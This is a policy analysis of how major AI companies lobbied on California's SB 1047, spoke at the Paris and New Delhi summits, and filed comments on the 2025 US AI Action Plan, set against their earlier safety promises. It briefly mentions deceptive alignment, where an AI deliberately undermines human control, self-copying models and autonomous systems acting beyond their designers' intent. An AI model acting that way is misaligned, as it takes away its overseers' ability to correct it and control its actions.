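Amazon again said little in its own name. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposed the companies and was unhappy with the August amendments, complained of "rare intense pushback" from Google and Amazon, but its complaint does not show what Amazon objected to. Two trade associations that also had Google as a member, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, spoke for Amazon's side of the industry.

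Nvidia is missing from Transformer's list of major AI companies that lobbied against the bill or belonged to groups that did. Nvidia may still have had a view, but it had less directly at stake because the bill put duties on developers and operators of computing clusters, not on chip sellers.

The trade groups were much blunter than their members. The Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote in March that the bill would "limit competition and slow innovation". When the Assembly passed it, Todd O'Boyle, the group's senior technology policy director, said lawmakers were acting on "science fiction fantasies" (Chamber of Progress, *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*). Google could not easily have said that itself after the heads of its AI laboratory signed the extinction statement.

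Transformer notes that a trade group's members don't necessarily share all its positions. But Google and Amazon belonged to a group that mocked dangers the two companies had promised the White House they would test for.

### The objections, and what the sponsors replied

Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because he thought the law should regulate uses of AI rather than models. He wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). CalChamber had similarly argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, replied that the bill held AI companies to the same standards as the makers of nearly all other products.

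Rules on how AI is used make sense for hiring software or medical devices, whose users can be fined or sued. They do much less to stop someone who has already decided to break the law to build a biological weapon, and they do nothing about loss of control when the user has done nothing wrong. For the harms SB 1047 covered, the developer is often the only party a legal duty could influence in time to prevent them.

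Newsom also wrote that "smaller, specialized models" could be just as dangerous as those the bill covered, according to the law firm Covington & Burling's summary of his message. That is a serious criticism of a threshold based on computing power, but it is a reason to cover more models, which fits poorly with his complaint that the bill went too far.

Others said that safety rules should come from the federal government. In a May letter published by the software trade group SIIA (2024), a coalition said that the federal government was already dealing with the issue "appropriately" and that a state law would add confusion. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener in August that it supported federal regulation. Wiener said that he too would prefer one strong federal law, but that Congress had not passed one and he did not expect it to. He recalled that technology companies had predicted an exodus from California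 over its 2018 privacy law, and that it never came.

The bill also deferred to any federal law that overrode it and directed developers to consider guidance from federal standards bodies. Much of the federal work that opponents cited depended on President Biden's executive order, which the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal. Trump revoked the order less than four months after the veto. A company could sincerely fear fifty different state laws, but by August 2024 it had little reason to expect Congress to pass a national law instead.

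The complaint about open models had more substance. Anyone can download and alter these models, which include Meta's Llama. Meta said developers would stop releasing them for fear of being held liable for what strangers did with them. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed.

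The sponsors answered that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, and that anyone who spent more than $10 million on a large fine-tuning run took over responsibility for the result. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible for what others had made of its model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection admitted in June that it was not clear any developer could keep a model safe when others fine-tuned it below the threshold. OpenAI's models began to change their behavior after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads. According to leaked figures that the committee treated with caution, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens.

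The final bill eased the problem by requiring reasonable care instead of assurance, but did not solve it. The problem affected Meta most, because its strategy depended on open models. It explains Google's opposition less well, since Google sold access to its most capable models rather than giving them away.

The last objection was that the harms were speculative. NetChoice, another trade association, and its allies called them "theoretical" in their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to Wiener that the bill seemed skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks".

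Wiener and his co-sponsors told Lovely they were concerned with catastrophes far short of extinction. Supporters such as Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, thought the dangers could emerge within years. The bill covered models that did not exist yet, so the absence of past catastrophes was weak evidence that those models would be safe. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had taken the risk of weapons and cyberattacks seriously enough to test for it when testing was voluntary.

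### The Seoul commitments beside the bill

In May 2024, the California Senate approved SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. That month, Google, Microsoft and Amazon joined other developers in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to assess the severe risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. Each also agreed to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish its safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

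| Subject | What the companies had promised | What SB 1047 would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Test for them before release (White House, Seoul) | Test for critical harm and keep records that others can check |
| Safety plan | Publish a framework with thresholds of the company's own choosing (Seoul) | Publish a protocol that meets a legal standard of reasonable care |
| A model that is too dangerous | Do not develop or deploy it (Seoul) | Do not release it or use it commercially |
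| Theft of model files | Protect them (White House) | Protect them |
| Outside scrutiny | Use outside testers (White House) and let governments help test (Bletchley) | Pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Incidents | Share information about risks (White House) | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours |
| Cloud customers | No joint promise, though Microsoft had proposed checks | Identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model |
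| Consequence of a breach | Damage to reputation | Penalties, damages and court orders |

When the Assembly passed the bill, Wiener said that it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made", according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. He was right about the testing, the written plan, the protection of model files and the refusal to release a dangerous model, all of which Google had promised voluntarily before it opposed making them law. The Seoul text was stricter than the bill on one point, since the bill would have let a company finish training a dangerous model as long as it kept the model out of use. The audits, the 72-hour deadline and the checks on cloud customers went beyond anything the companies had jointly promised, so they could fairly object to those as new burdens.

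The larger difference was that the Seoul commitments let each company decide which risks were intolerable and whether its own model posed them, while SB 1047 would have let the attorney general challenge that decision in court. In an August notice to Assembly members, a coalition led by CalChamber opposed the bill and cited its members' earlier White House commitments as a reason to leave AI safety to a national approach. CCIA (2024), a computer industry association, published the notice.

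### Change of belief, or first test?

Newspapers and supporters of the bill saw the industry's reaction as a reversal. The NZ Herald called it an "about-face". Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, said in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (2024) that the lobbying showed that the companies wanted to "play by their own rules".

Aguirre's description fits Google better than Microsoft, but even Google had not asked for anything like this bill in 2023. Google's public objections were about innovation, California's appeal to developers and whether the bill addressed known risks. In them, Google did not claim that its researchers had been wrong about extinction, or cite any new finding that frontier models were safer than people had feared in 2023.

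SB 1047 can be seen as the first serious test of the companies' 2023 promises against a proposed law with penalties. In 2023 a company could call for regulation without accepting any particular duty, but the bill would have imposed costs and a deadline, and allowed a state official to sue.

Anthropic's response shows that a developer could accept those terms. Google and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic, which would have faced the same duties for any model above the threshold. It demanded changes, won many of them, and then judged the bill worth having. Google kept opposing the amended version. It may have thought catastrophe less likely than Anthropic did, trusted state regulators less, or cared more about the cost, but its letters are not enough to determine which. None of these reasons would require Google to have changed its mind since 2023.

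Resistance to SB 1047 came before Trump's return to office and DeepSeek's model, but opponents were already citing competition with China. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed on its campaign website that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development".

In 2025 California considered a milder bill on frontier models, with a maximum civil penalty of $1 million. The Chamber of Progress also opposed this bill, while TechNet and CalChamber opposed it unless lawmakers amended it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic supported it.

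## What changed at the Paris summit in February 2025

On 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks into Trump's second term, France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. More than 1,000 people took part, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Britain had limited its summit to about 100. Pichai spoke on the first day and US Vice President JD Vance on the second.

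### Pichai's speech

"The biggest risk could be missing out," Pichai told the leaders near the end of his speech, a clear example of the missed-opportunity framing.

Google published Pichai's prepared text as *The AI Action Summit* (2025). Most of it describes benefits, such as flood forecasts, eye screening and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Pichai then said countries would need four things: people who invent and adopt AI, infrastructure, trained workers, and bold but responsible use. He covered the dangers under the last of these, mentioning factual errors, misuse such as deepfakes, the effect on jobs, the demand for energy, and the digital divide between people with and without access to technology. He had already played down the threat to jobs, citing an estimate that AI would automate 7% of jobs in Europe and assist with a majority of them.

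In the text of his speech, Pichai used "risk" or "risks" three times: once about misuse, once when advising governments to address risks without "stymying innovation", and once about missing out. He used "opportunity" seven times. He did not mention extinction, weapons or loss of control, and he used "safety" only about people escaping the Los Angeles wildfires.

He did not mention China or American leadership either. He talked about Europe's competitiveness, which he said depended on productivity and therefore on adopting AI. The speech is a good example of only one of the two framings of 2025.

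Whether missing out is the biggest risk depends on which other risks it is compared with. It is a reasonable candidate next to deepfakes and factual errors, because people in a country that gets a useful technology late can lose a great deal while they wait. Pichai's family in Chennai waited five years for a telephone. Before it came, he sometimes made a four-hour round trip to fetch his mother's blood test results, only to find they weren't ready.

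The claim is much harder to defend when the other risk is extinction, since a country can recover from a late start. Pichai did not make that comparison. He argued that every generation fears what new technology will do to the next and is almost always wrong, and he recalled his discomfort at watching his children learn math on smartphones. That addresses fears of social change, but not the fear of extinction in the statement Hassabis signed.

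Still, the speech is weak evidence that Pichai had become less worried about catastrophe. He does not seem to have raised it in a prepared speech in 2023 either. The closest earlier match for the Paris speech is his keynote at the United Nations in September 2024, another prepared address to governments. He already spoke of a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" there, before Trump had won the election, according to Google's transcript, *UN Summit of the Future*. In Paris he also went beyond his prepared text. Business Today's *Sundar Pichai At Paris AI Summit* (2025) reported that he conceded AI was a dual-use technology, one that people can use for good or harm.

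His policy requests had changed less than his tone. Pichai gave four tests of good policy:

- It addresses risks without holding back innovation.
- It builds on existing laws and fills the gaps, rather than starting afresh.
- It is consistent across countries.
- It drives investment in infrastructure, people and adoption, including adoption by governments themselves.

The second test is close to Google's position in June 2023, when it opposed a single AI regulator. On the third, Pichai had also wanted treaties between countries in 2023, but his reason in Paris was that AI "can't flourish" under a patchwork of rules. To meet the fourth, governments would have to become customers.

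### Hassabis and Microsoft

Hassabis, who attended the summit, warned in an Axios (2025) interview that week that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep safe. Rules had to be international, he said, or "you'll get nations competing". He also worried about how to stop bad actors from repurposing AI, especially as developers built agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own. Those systems would be more useful, but also more powerful in the wrong hands.

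Pichai and Hassabis both wanted countries to agree on rules, Pichai so that AI could spread and Hassabis so that it would be safe. Hassabis was less hopeful than he had been in 2023, when he cited the slow response to climate change as a mistake to avoid. In Paris he cited climate as evidence that countries were cooperating less, which he said "doesn't bode well".

Some of the difference comes from the setting, since Pichai was giving a keynote to heads of government and Hassabis was answering a reporter. Hassabis did not repeat the comparison with nuclear war in the remarks Axios published, but he still talked about danger, which he could easily have avoided at this summit.

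Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, led the company's delegation. The following week, in Microsoft's *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit*, she urged everyone who wanted to use advanced AI to read the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that governments had asked Bengio to lead. She wrote that the report should compel more research into gaps in the evidence and better ways of reducing risk. Her other priorities were a common format for companies' voluntary safety reports and free, open-source safety tools.

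Crampton said more about safety than Pichai had, though she was writing for professional readers. She did not repeat Smith's 2023 call for licensing, and none of her three priorities would have put a legal duty on Microsoft.

Many of the companies that joined the Seoul commitments had published their promised safety frameworks, according to CSIS, but none presented its framework at the summit itself, and companies used the stage to show new products. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article by the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defense think tank RUSI, describes presentations on frameworks and security threats that participants hurriedly organized in hotels around the city. The main stage therefore made it look as if the companies had cut back on safety work more than they had.

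### Vance's speech and the two refusals

Vance began by telling the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he called "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". *Remarks* (Vance, 2025) makes four main points: American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American policy would favor workers. Vance said that building power plants and chip factories, not "hand-wringing about safety", would win the AI future.

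Vance attacked two European Union laws, the Digital Services Act on online content and the GDPR on privacy. He also warned governments against cheap technology from authoritarian regimes, an apparent reference to China, which he did not name, according to Hallam's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). He was less absolute at the end, saying that not all safety concerns would be abandoned but that the focus now had to be on opportunity, according to lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), a version whose grammar an AI program corrected.

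In a passage especially relevant to companies like Google and Microsoft, Vance said that the people who demanded regulation most aggressively were very often those who already led the market. When "a massive incumbent" asked for safety rules, he said, leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Skeptics had made the same accusation about the extinction statement in 2023, but now the American government was making it, and a company that repeated Microsoft's request for licensing could expect to face it. Vance also mocked image generators that had shown George Washington as black, as Google's Gemini had done a year earlier. Google nonetheless cited his speech in its filing to the White House the next month.

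The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, diversity, inclusivity and the environment, according to CSIS. The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but thought the text offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, gave the same reasons in a letter to another member of the House of Lords that July.

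If the British reasons were sincere, the two governments refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. The Americans objected to the amount of international governance in the text, while the British thought it lacked substance. The document gives some support to the security objection, since Digital Watch's copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) opens with a note that it covers only civil uses of AI.

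But some doubted the British account. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. A British industry body welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street insisted, "This isn't about the US."

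### What the declaration left out

The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 58 countries, including China, as well as the European Union and the African Union Commission. Other counts are as high as 61.

Unlike the governments at Bletchley, the Paris signatories did not mention catastrophic harm or its two sources, misuse and loss of control. Their declaration uses the word "risks" once, about "information integrity" (the accuracy of public information). "Safe" appears mainly in lists of adjectives such as "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The signatories commended the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and "noted" the companies' voluntary commitments.

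The omission also left earlier work unfinished. At Seoul, governments had agreed to identify the thresholds at which the risks of frontier models would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. As Transformer's *Leaked* pointed out, the Paris text did not mention those thresholds or any plan to develop them. It did launch an incubator for public-interest AI and networks to study AI's effects on energy and jobs.

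Bengio wrote that the summit had missed an opportunity to take the major risks seriously, and Amodei also called it a "missed opportunity". Pichai used almost the same words to make the opposite complaint.

### From safety to action, security and innovation

Britain called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, and France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. Governments were already using the French name in the text they agreed in Seoul in May 2024, when Biden was still president.

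A few days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. There were rumors at the summit that the American institute would soon drop "Safety" from its name too. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Of the new names, "security" suggests attacks and weapons, which fits Britain's complaint about the declaration, while "standards and innovation" suggests help for business. Neither name proves that its government had stopped worrying about catastrophe. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said in a remark Ó hÉigeartaigh quoted after the summit that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

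### Who set the agenda

The summit had set aside catastrophic risk before Vice President JD Vance arrived. Transformer published a draft declaration dated 30 January that was almost identical to the final text. On 7 February officials in Brussels sent member governments the version "to be adopted" in Paris, according to the cover note to the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). On the day Vance spoke, R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* credited him with changing the worldwide debate on AI policy, and he certainly changed what other governments could expect from Washington.

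American officials could have influenced the drafting earlier. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Times* reported that the United States had insisted that the declaration not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final declaration refers repeatedly to the United Nations and discusses AI's energy use. If the report is right, the drafters rejected the last two demands and met only the first, which matched what the French organizers already thought. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", and the organizers promised "a shift from science fiction to reality" in their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*.

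France also wanted investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI in the country and advertised its nuclear electricity with the slogan "Plug, baby, plug". But he did not share Vance's hostility to regulation, and told the summit that AI needed rules to move forward. Observers therefore disagreed about how far apart the two men were. An Associated Press report in The Journal described Vance's remarks as a sharp contrast to a summit mostly about disinformation and AI for the public interest, whereas CSIS thought Vance and Macron clearly agreed on playing down risk. The two leaders disagreed about regulating AI already in use, but neither had put catastrophic risk on the agenda.

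Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and the summit's co-chair, acknowledged that some people worried about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but said that only humans held the key to their shared future (Modi, 2025). He still called for global standards to address risks.

The organizers consulted 800 companies and civil society groups, so the companies had a chance to influence the program, but that figure does not show what any company asked for or got. On stage, Pichai and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, both urged faster adoption. OpenAI executives told Axios that in private, government leaders cared more about getting data centers built in their countries than about safety (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*). OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but the leaders' public investment announcements support the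 claim.

The French hosts set the direction, and the companies found governments that already wanted to hear about opportunity. The American election cannot explain the summit's name, which governments were using six months before the vote, but it may have affected how far the hosts pushed safety aside. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, thought Paris was partly about "adapting to post-election political realities" and admitted that he had underestimated the speed of the change.

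### Pichai in New Delhi, a year later

India named the next meeting the AI Impact Summit. Pichai spoke in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, and Google published his remarks as *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* (2026). The speech was less than half as long as his Paris speech, which explains some of the lower counts below.

| Word or subject in the prepared text | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
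|---|---|---|
| "Risk" or "risks" | 3 | 1 |
| "Opportunity" | 7 | 2 |
| "Missing out" | 1 | 0 |
| Extinction or loss of control | 0 | 0 |
| China | 0 | 0 |

Pichai dropped his most striking line but kept much of the surrounding argument. In both cities he said that the benefits of AI were not guaranteed and that the digital divide must not become an "AI divide". In New Delhi he treated access to computing, worker training and tools for identifying AI-generated content as matters of responsibility. He called trust "the bedrock of adoption". He wanted governments, as regulators, to address "key risks", but did not specify any.

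Hassabis also went to New Delhi, where he again talked about danger in an interview. He told Bloomberg Television that there were two main kinds of risk, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*. Bad actors could use helpful technology to do harm, and increasingly autonomous systems could do things "that maybe we didn't intend when we designed them". He doubted that existing institutions were strong enough to cope. Pichai left the second risk, loss of control, out of both summit speeches.

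## What the companies asked for in the 2025 US AI Action Plan

On 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened, the Trump administration asked the public what to include in its AI strategy, the AI Action Plan. The companies' replies are the closest counterpart to their 2023 policy papers, because in both the companies told the federal government what they wanted it to do about AI.

### The request

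The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) followed from an executive order that Trump had signed two weeks earlier. Officials wrote that the plan would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. They also wrote that Biden's order of October 2023 had hampered innovation, so companies could easily tell which answers the government hoped for.

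Still, respondents were free to write about danger. The officials listed twenty topics, including "risks", cybersecurity, national security and "technical and safety standards", and invited comments on any other. Some advocacy groups did write about danger. Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, wanted the government to classify frontier models as critical infrastructure so that developers would have to report cyber incidents (Lima-Strong, 2025, *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*). The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, asked for federal oversight of safety protocols. Companies that left catastrophic risk out of their replies therefore chose to do so, though the notice made it easy.

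Lima-Strong reports that NetChoice, the trade association that had fought SB 1047, used its response to urge the administration to settle antitrust cases against "major AI investors and innovators", including the one over Google's search business.

Respondents had until 15 March to submit up to 15 pages. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported in March that the White House had received 8,755 comments. The government released the comments on 24 April, and NITRD, the federal computing-research office that collected them, now counts 10,068 published responses. Respondents had to agree that the government could reuse their text without attribution, so it is hard to prove that any passage of the final plan came from a particular company.

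### Google's twelve pages

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), dated 13 March, states the company's position much more plainly than Pichai's speech in Paris a month earlier. Google wrote that AI policymaking had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" and had often ignored the harm misguided regulation could do to innovation, competitiveness and scientific leadership. It said this was beginning to change under the new administration. The first page quotes Vance's call in Paris to "catch lightning in a bottle".

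In July 2023 Google had promised the Biden White House to work "to proactively manage the risks of AI", as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Google's complaint about government policy doesn't strictly conflict with that promise, which concerned its own conduct. But Google had helped make some of the policy it was now complaining about.

Google offered no evidence that the attention to risk had been disproportionate. Its footnotes cite its own publications, government documents, consultants and news articles, and the only academic paper is a 2013 study of patents. This is typical of the industry. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on AI rules, found that civil society groups cited each type of evidence two to three times as often as businesses did, and that businesses cited mostly websites. Google's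 sentence shows what the company wanted Washington to hear, but not that it had learned anything reassuring about frontier models.

Most of the filing is a list of requests:

- **Energy.** Google called a possible shortage of new power the "core constraint" on AI infrastructure in the near term. It cited a projection that data centers' demand for AI would grow by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026, and asked for faster permits and more transmission lines.
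- **Export controls.** Google objected to the AI Diffusion rule, a measure from Biden's last week in office that limited exports of advanced chips to most countries. The rule placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies, it said. Google also wanted more resources for the agency that enforces export controls, including better tools against smuggling.
- **State laws.** It asked for federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, which it called "properly a federal prerogative". A law like SB 1047 would have fallen squarely within that description.
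- **Training data.** Google wanted to keep the freedom to train models on publicly available copyrighted work, which would spare developers "lengthy negotiations" with the owners, and to use publicly available personal data under privacy law.

Google also wanted the patent office to keep a procedure for challenging weak patents. In support, it pointed out that the number of American patents granted to Chinese holders had risen by over 30% in a year. Competitiveness is a theme throughout the twelve-page document, but Google named China only here, in an argument about patent reviews, a routine concern for any large technology company.

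Google's passage on legal responsibility is more relevant to catastrophe. Google argued that whoever has most control over a step in a system's life should be responsible for that step, and that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". This is a reasonable rule for ordinary products, since a developer often cannot see what a customer does with its model. For weapons, it does little to deter the user, which is also the weakness of Newsom's case for regulating uses rather than models. Google also opposed compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or help adversaries get around a model's protections, and preferred the technical reports that companies already published voluntarily.

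Google went against the mood in Washington by recommending that the government keep its existing risk-management rules for using AI in national security, including restrictions on certain uses. The administration had inherited those rules from Biden.

### Government testing in Google's filing

Google's most serious discussion of danger comes on the tenth page. It wrote that rapid advances, "including progress toward Artificial General Intelligence", required new federal efforts to ensure American leadership and national security. It asked the administration to identify which capabilities of the strongest models could threaten national security, then work with companies on safeguards. It said it would be "particularly valuable" for the government to be able to test frontier models for dangers involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

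Google proposed that the Commerce Department and its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead work to create voluntary tests for major AI risks, write guidance on "responsible scaling" (adding safeguards as models become more capable), research ways to make models resistant to tampering, and support the growth of private testing firms. These proposals were close to the voluntary commitments Google had accepted at the White House and Bletchley in 2023.

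The new element was a proposed international norm of "home government" testing, which Google called "test once, run everywhere". A company whose model had capabilities critical to national security would work with its own government on a narrow set of rigorous tests. Other governments would recognize the results and let the company sell the model in their countries without further government evaluations.

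There is a good case for the idea, since testing whether a model helps someone build a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge that few governments have, and a dozen countries repeating the same test would add little. But a government that treats AI as a race has a motive to test its own companies leniently, and countries that relied on its results would have no independent check. Google also presented the idea partly as trade policy, asking Washington to keep foreign governments from requiring "duplicative pre-deployment testing" for entry to their markets. At Bletchley, the companies had welcomed testing by more than one government.

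Google did not mention loss of control in its filing. In 2023 it had promised the White House to check whether models could copy themselves, and in February 2025, five weeks before the filing, Google DeepMind had updated its safety framework to address deceptive alignment, the danger that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Since people inside Google were still working on the problem, the omission looks like a decision about emphasis rather than a change of belief.

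Google's public summary of the filing repeated the Vance quotation and mentioned "protocols and benchmarks around potential risks of frontier AI systems". It left out the complaint about disproportionate attention and the references to AGI, CBRN weapons and home-government testing. These omissions included both Google's harshest remark about safety policy and its strongest acknowledgment of danger.

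### Microsoft, Amazon and the missing Nvidia

Microsoft's filing was mainly about infrastructure. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, the company said it was investing more than $50 billion in American AI infrastructure in 2025. It called for a modern electric grid, permits for data centers, American manufacturing of grid equipment, access to government data for training, and a national effort to teach AI skills. Under trust and safety, it supported the use of AI in defense and cybersecurity, as well as laws against deepfake fraud. Smith had named deepfakes as his biggest worry in May 2023, so at least that concern had not changed.

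In 2023 Microsoft asked for a federal agency to license the most powerful frontier models. Dinesh's *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student's study of the filings, reports that in 2025 Microsoft argued instead for voluntary standards led by industry. Microsoft said these would give companies clearer definitions and more predictability. It also complained that conflicting rules diverted money from innovation to compliance, but the study names only Google, Amazon and OpenAI as asking outright for federal preemption. Of the three cloud companies, Microsoft had changed its position on the government's role the most, mainly because its earlier position was the most demanding.

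Amazon asked for faster approval of nuclear power projects and transmission lines, worker training, and international standards that would let companies follow similar rules in different countries. It wanted federal agencies to move from their own data centers to the cloud, which would mean more business for AWS. It also called differing state rules a "substantial risk" to business and asked for federal preemption.

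Amazon's leaders said less about catastrophe in 2023 than the other companies' leaders did, but in 2025 the company asked for federal support to "advance the science behind capability evaluations, for national security risks". Amazon had already promised such testing in the White House and Seoul commitments, which gave it a reason to want the government's help. Companies are poorly placed to judge on their own whether a model reveals something useful about nuclear weapons. Sharing the science with the government would also give Amazon tests that customers and regulators might trust.

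Nvidia probably did not comment on the plan. Dinesh names it among the eight leading AI companies that try to influence federal rules, but lists only the other seven as having commented. His list isn't an official register, and a company can also comment through a trade association. Not commenting would fit Nvidia's earlier habits, since by his count it lobbied on one AI bill in 2024, while Microsoft lobbied on thirty. Huang was arguing against export controls elsewhere.

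### The joint filing on copyright

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also spoke through AI Progress, a coalition whose other members were Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. Its six-page letter of 14 March dealt almost entirely with copyright (AI Progress, 2025). The coalition asked the government to affirm that training a model on publicly available works is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission or payment. It argued that a model learns statistical patterns from books and pictures and is not meant to reproduce them.

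The coalition opposed statutory licensing, a system in which the law sets payment terms and developers can use works without negotiating with each owner. It wrote that officials would have to pay royalties on billions of works, many of them anonymous or unclaimed. It also asked the government to prohibit efforts to force companies to disclose or give access to source code, algorithms and datasets.

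The last request goes beyond copyright. Taken literally, it would stop a regulator from demanding to see the code or training data of a model it suspected was dangerous. The coalition didn't discuss that case or mention catastrophic risk in its letter. It argued that disclosure would give confidential information to foreign competitors.

The coalition also borrowed the government's words. Officials had said they wanted to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private-sector innovation, and the coalition wrote that it shared the aim of preventing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements that hamper private-sector AI innovation". Word counts from the 2025 filings therefore partly reflect the wording of the government's request, not just what companies believed.

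### How Anthropic's requests differed

Anthropic belonged to the same coalition and answered the same request, but its filing was much more urgent. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic projected that frontier systems might rival Nobel laureates in reasoning as early as late 2026. It wrote in bold type that the government must be able "to rapidly assess any powerful AI system, foreign or domestic" for uses and misuses that affect national security. It also asked for testing of biological and cyber risks through the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute.

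The companies disagreed most over chips. Google wanted the Diffusion rule loosened, while Anthropic wanted controls on more chips, including Nvidia's H20, which was then exempt. Anthropic also wanted agreements with other countries to prevent smuggling. Google and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic, which was asking for stricter limits than either of them. The companies did not disagree about energy. Anthropic thought American AI developers would need another 50 gigawatts by 2027.

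The table compares the companies' requests with the plan the administration published in July. A dash means that the accounts by Dinesh, PYMNTS and Lima-Strong mention no request on that subject.

| Subject | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Anthropic | Plan of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Faster permits, more transmission | Modern grid, data-center permits | Nuclear projects, transmission | 50 more gigawatts by 2027 | Faster permits |
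| Preemption | Yes, for frontier models | Complained of conflicting rules | Yes | — | Less AI funding for states with "burdensome" rules |
| Export controls | Loosen the Diffusion rule, improve enforcement | — | — | Tighten, including on the H20 | Stronger enforcement |
| Copyright | Fair use | Fair use, through AI Progress | Fair use, through AI Progress | Fair use, through AI Progress | No position |
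| Model testing | Voluntary, led by NIST, with home-government tests | Voluntary industry standards | Federal support for the science | Federal capacity to test any powerful model | Federal evaluations and guidelines |
| Catastrophic risk | CBRN and cyber dangers | — | National security risks | Biological and cyber dangers | CBRN and cyber dangers, biosecurity |

Anthropic had a reputation as the most worried of the large developers, but it too made its case to this administration on national security grounds. It differed from the others in the date it projected, its demand that the government build testing capacity, and its willingness to ask for chip controls that would reduce other American companies' sales.

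### What the administration adopted

The administration published the plan on 23 July 2025, with 30 policy goals under three headings: innovation, infrastructure and international leadership. Amazon welcomed it and said the plan's initiatives "closely align" with the company's efforts and investments.

Energy was the companies' clearest success. The plan called for faster permits for data centers and the power plants that serve them, which all three companies had wanted. In their filings, OpenAI had asked for data centers to be excused from certain environmental reviews, and Meta had asked for a nationwide permit for them under the Clean Water Act. The administration took up both ideas. Dinesh argues that such close matches cannot be coincidence, partly because administrative law obliges agencies to consider comments. That obligation applies to binding regulations, not to strategies like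 the plan, but the matches are still good evidence that officials read the filings or heard the same proposals from lobbyists.

The companies' requests are weaker evidence that the companies changed the government's direction, since the administration had already said in its request for comments that it wanted fewer burdens on industry. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026), published the following March, again called for faster permits, but it also asked Congress to ensure that households did not pay higher electricity bills because of new data centers.

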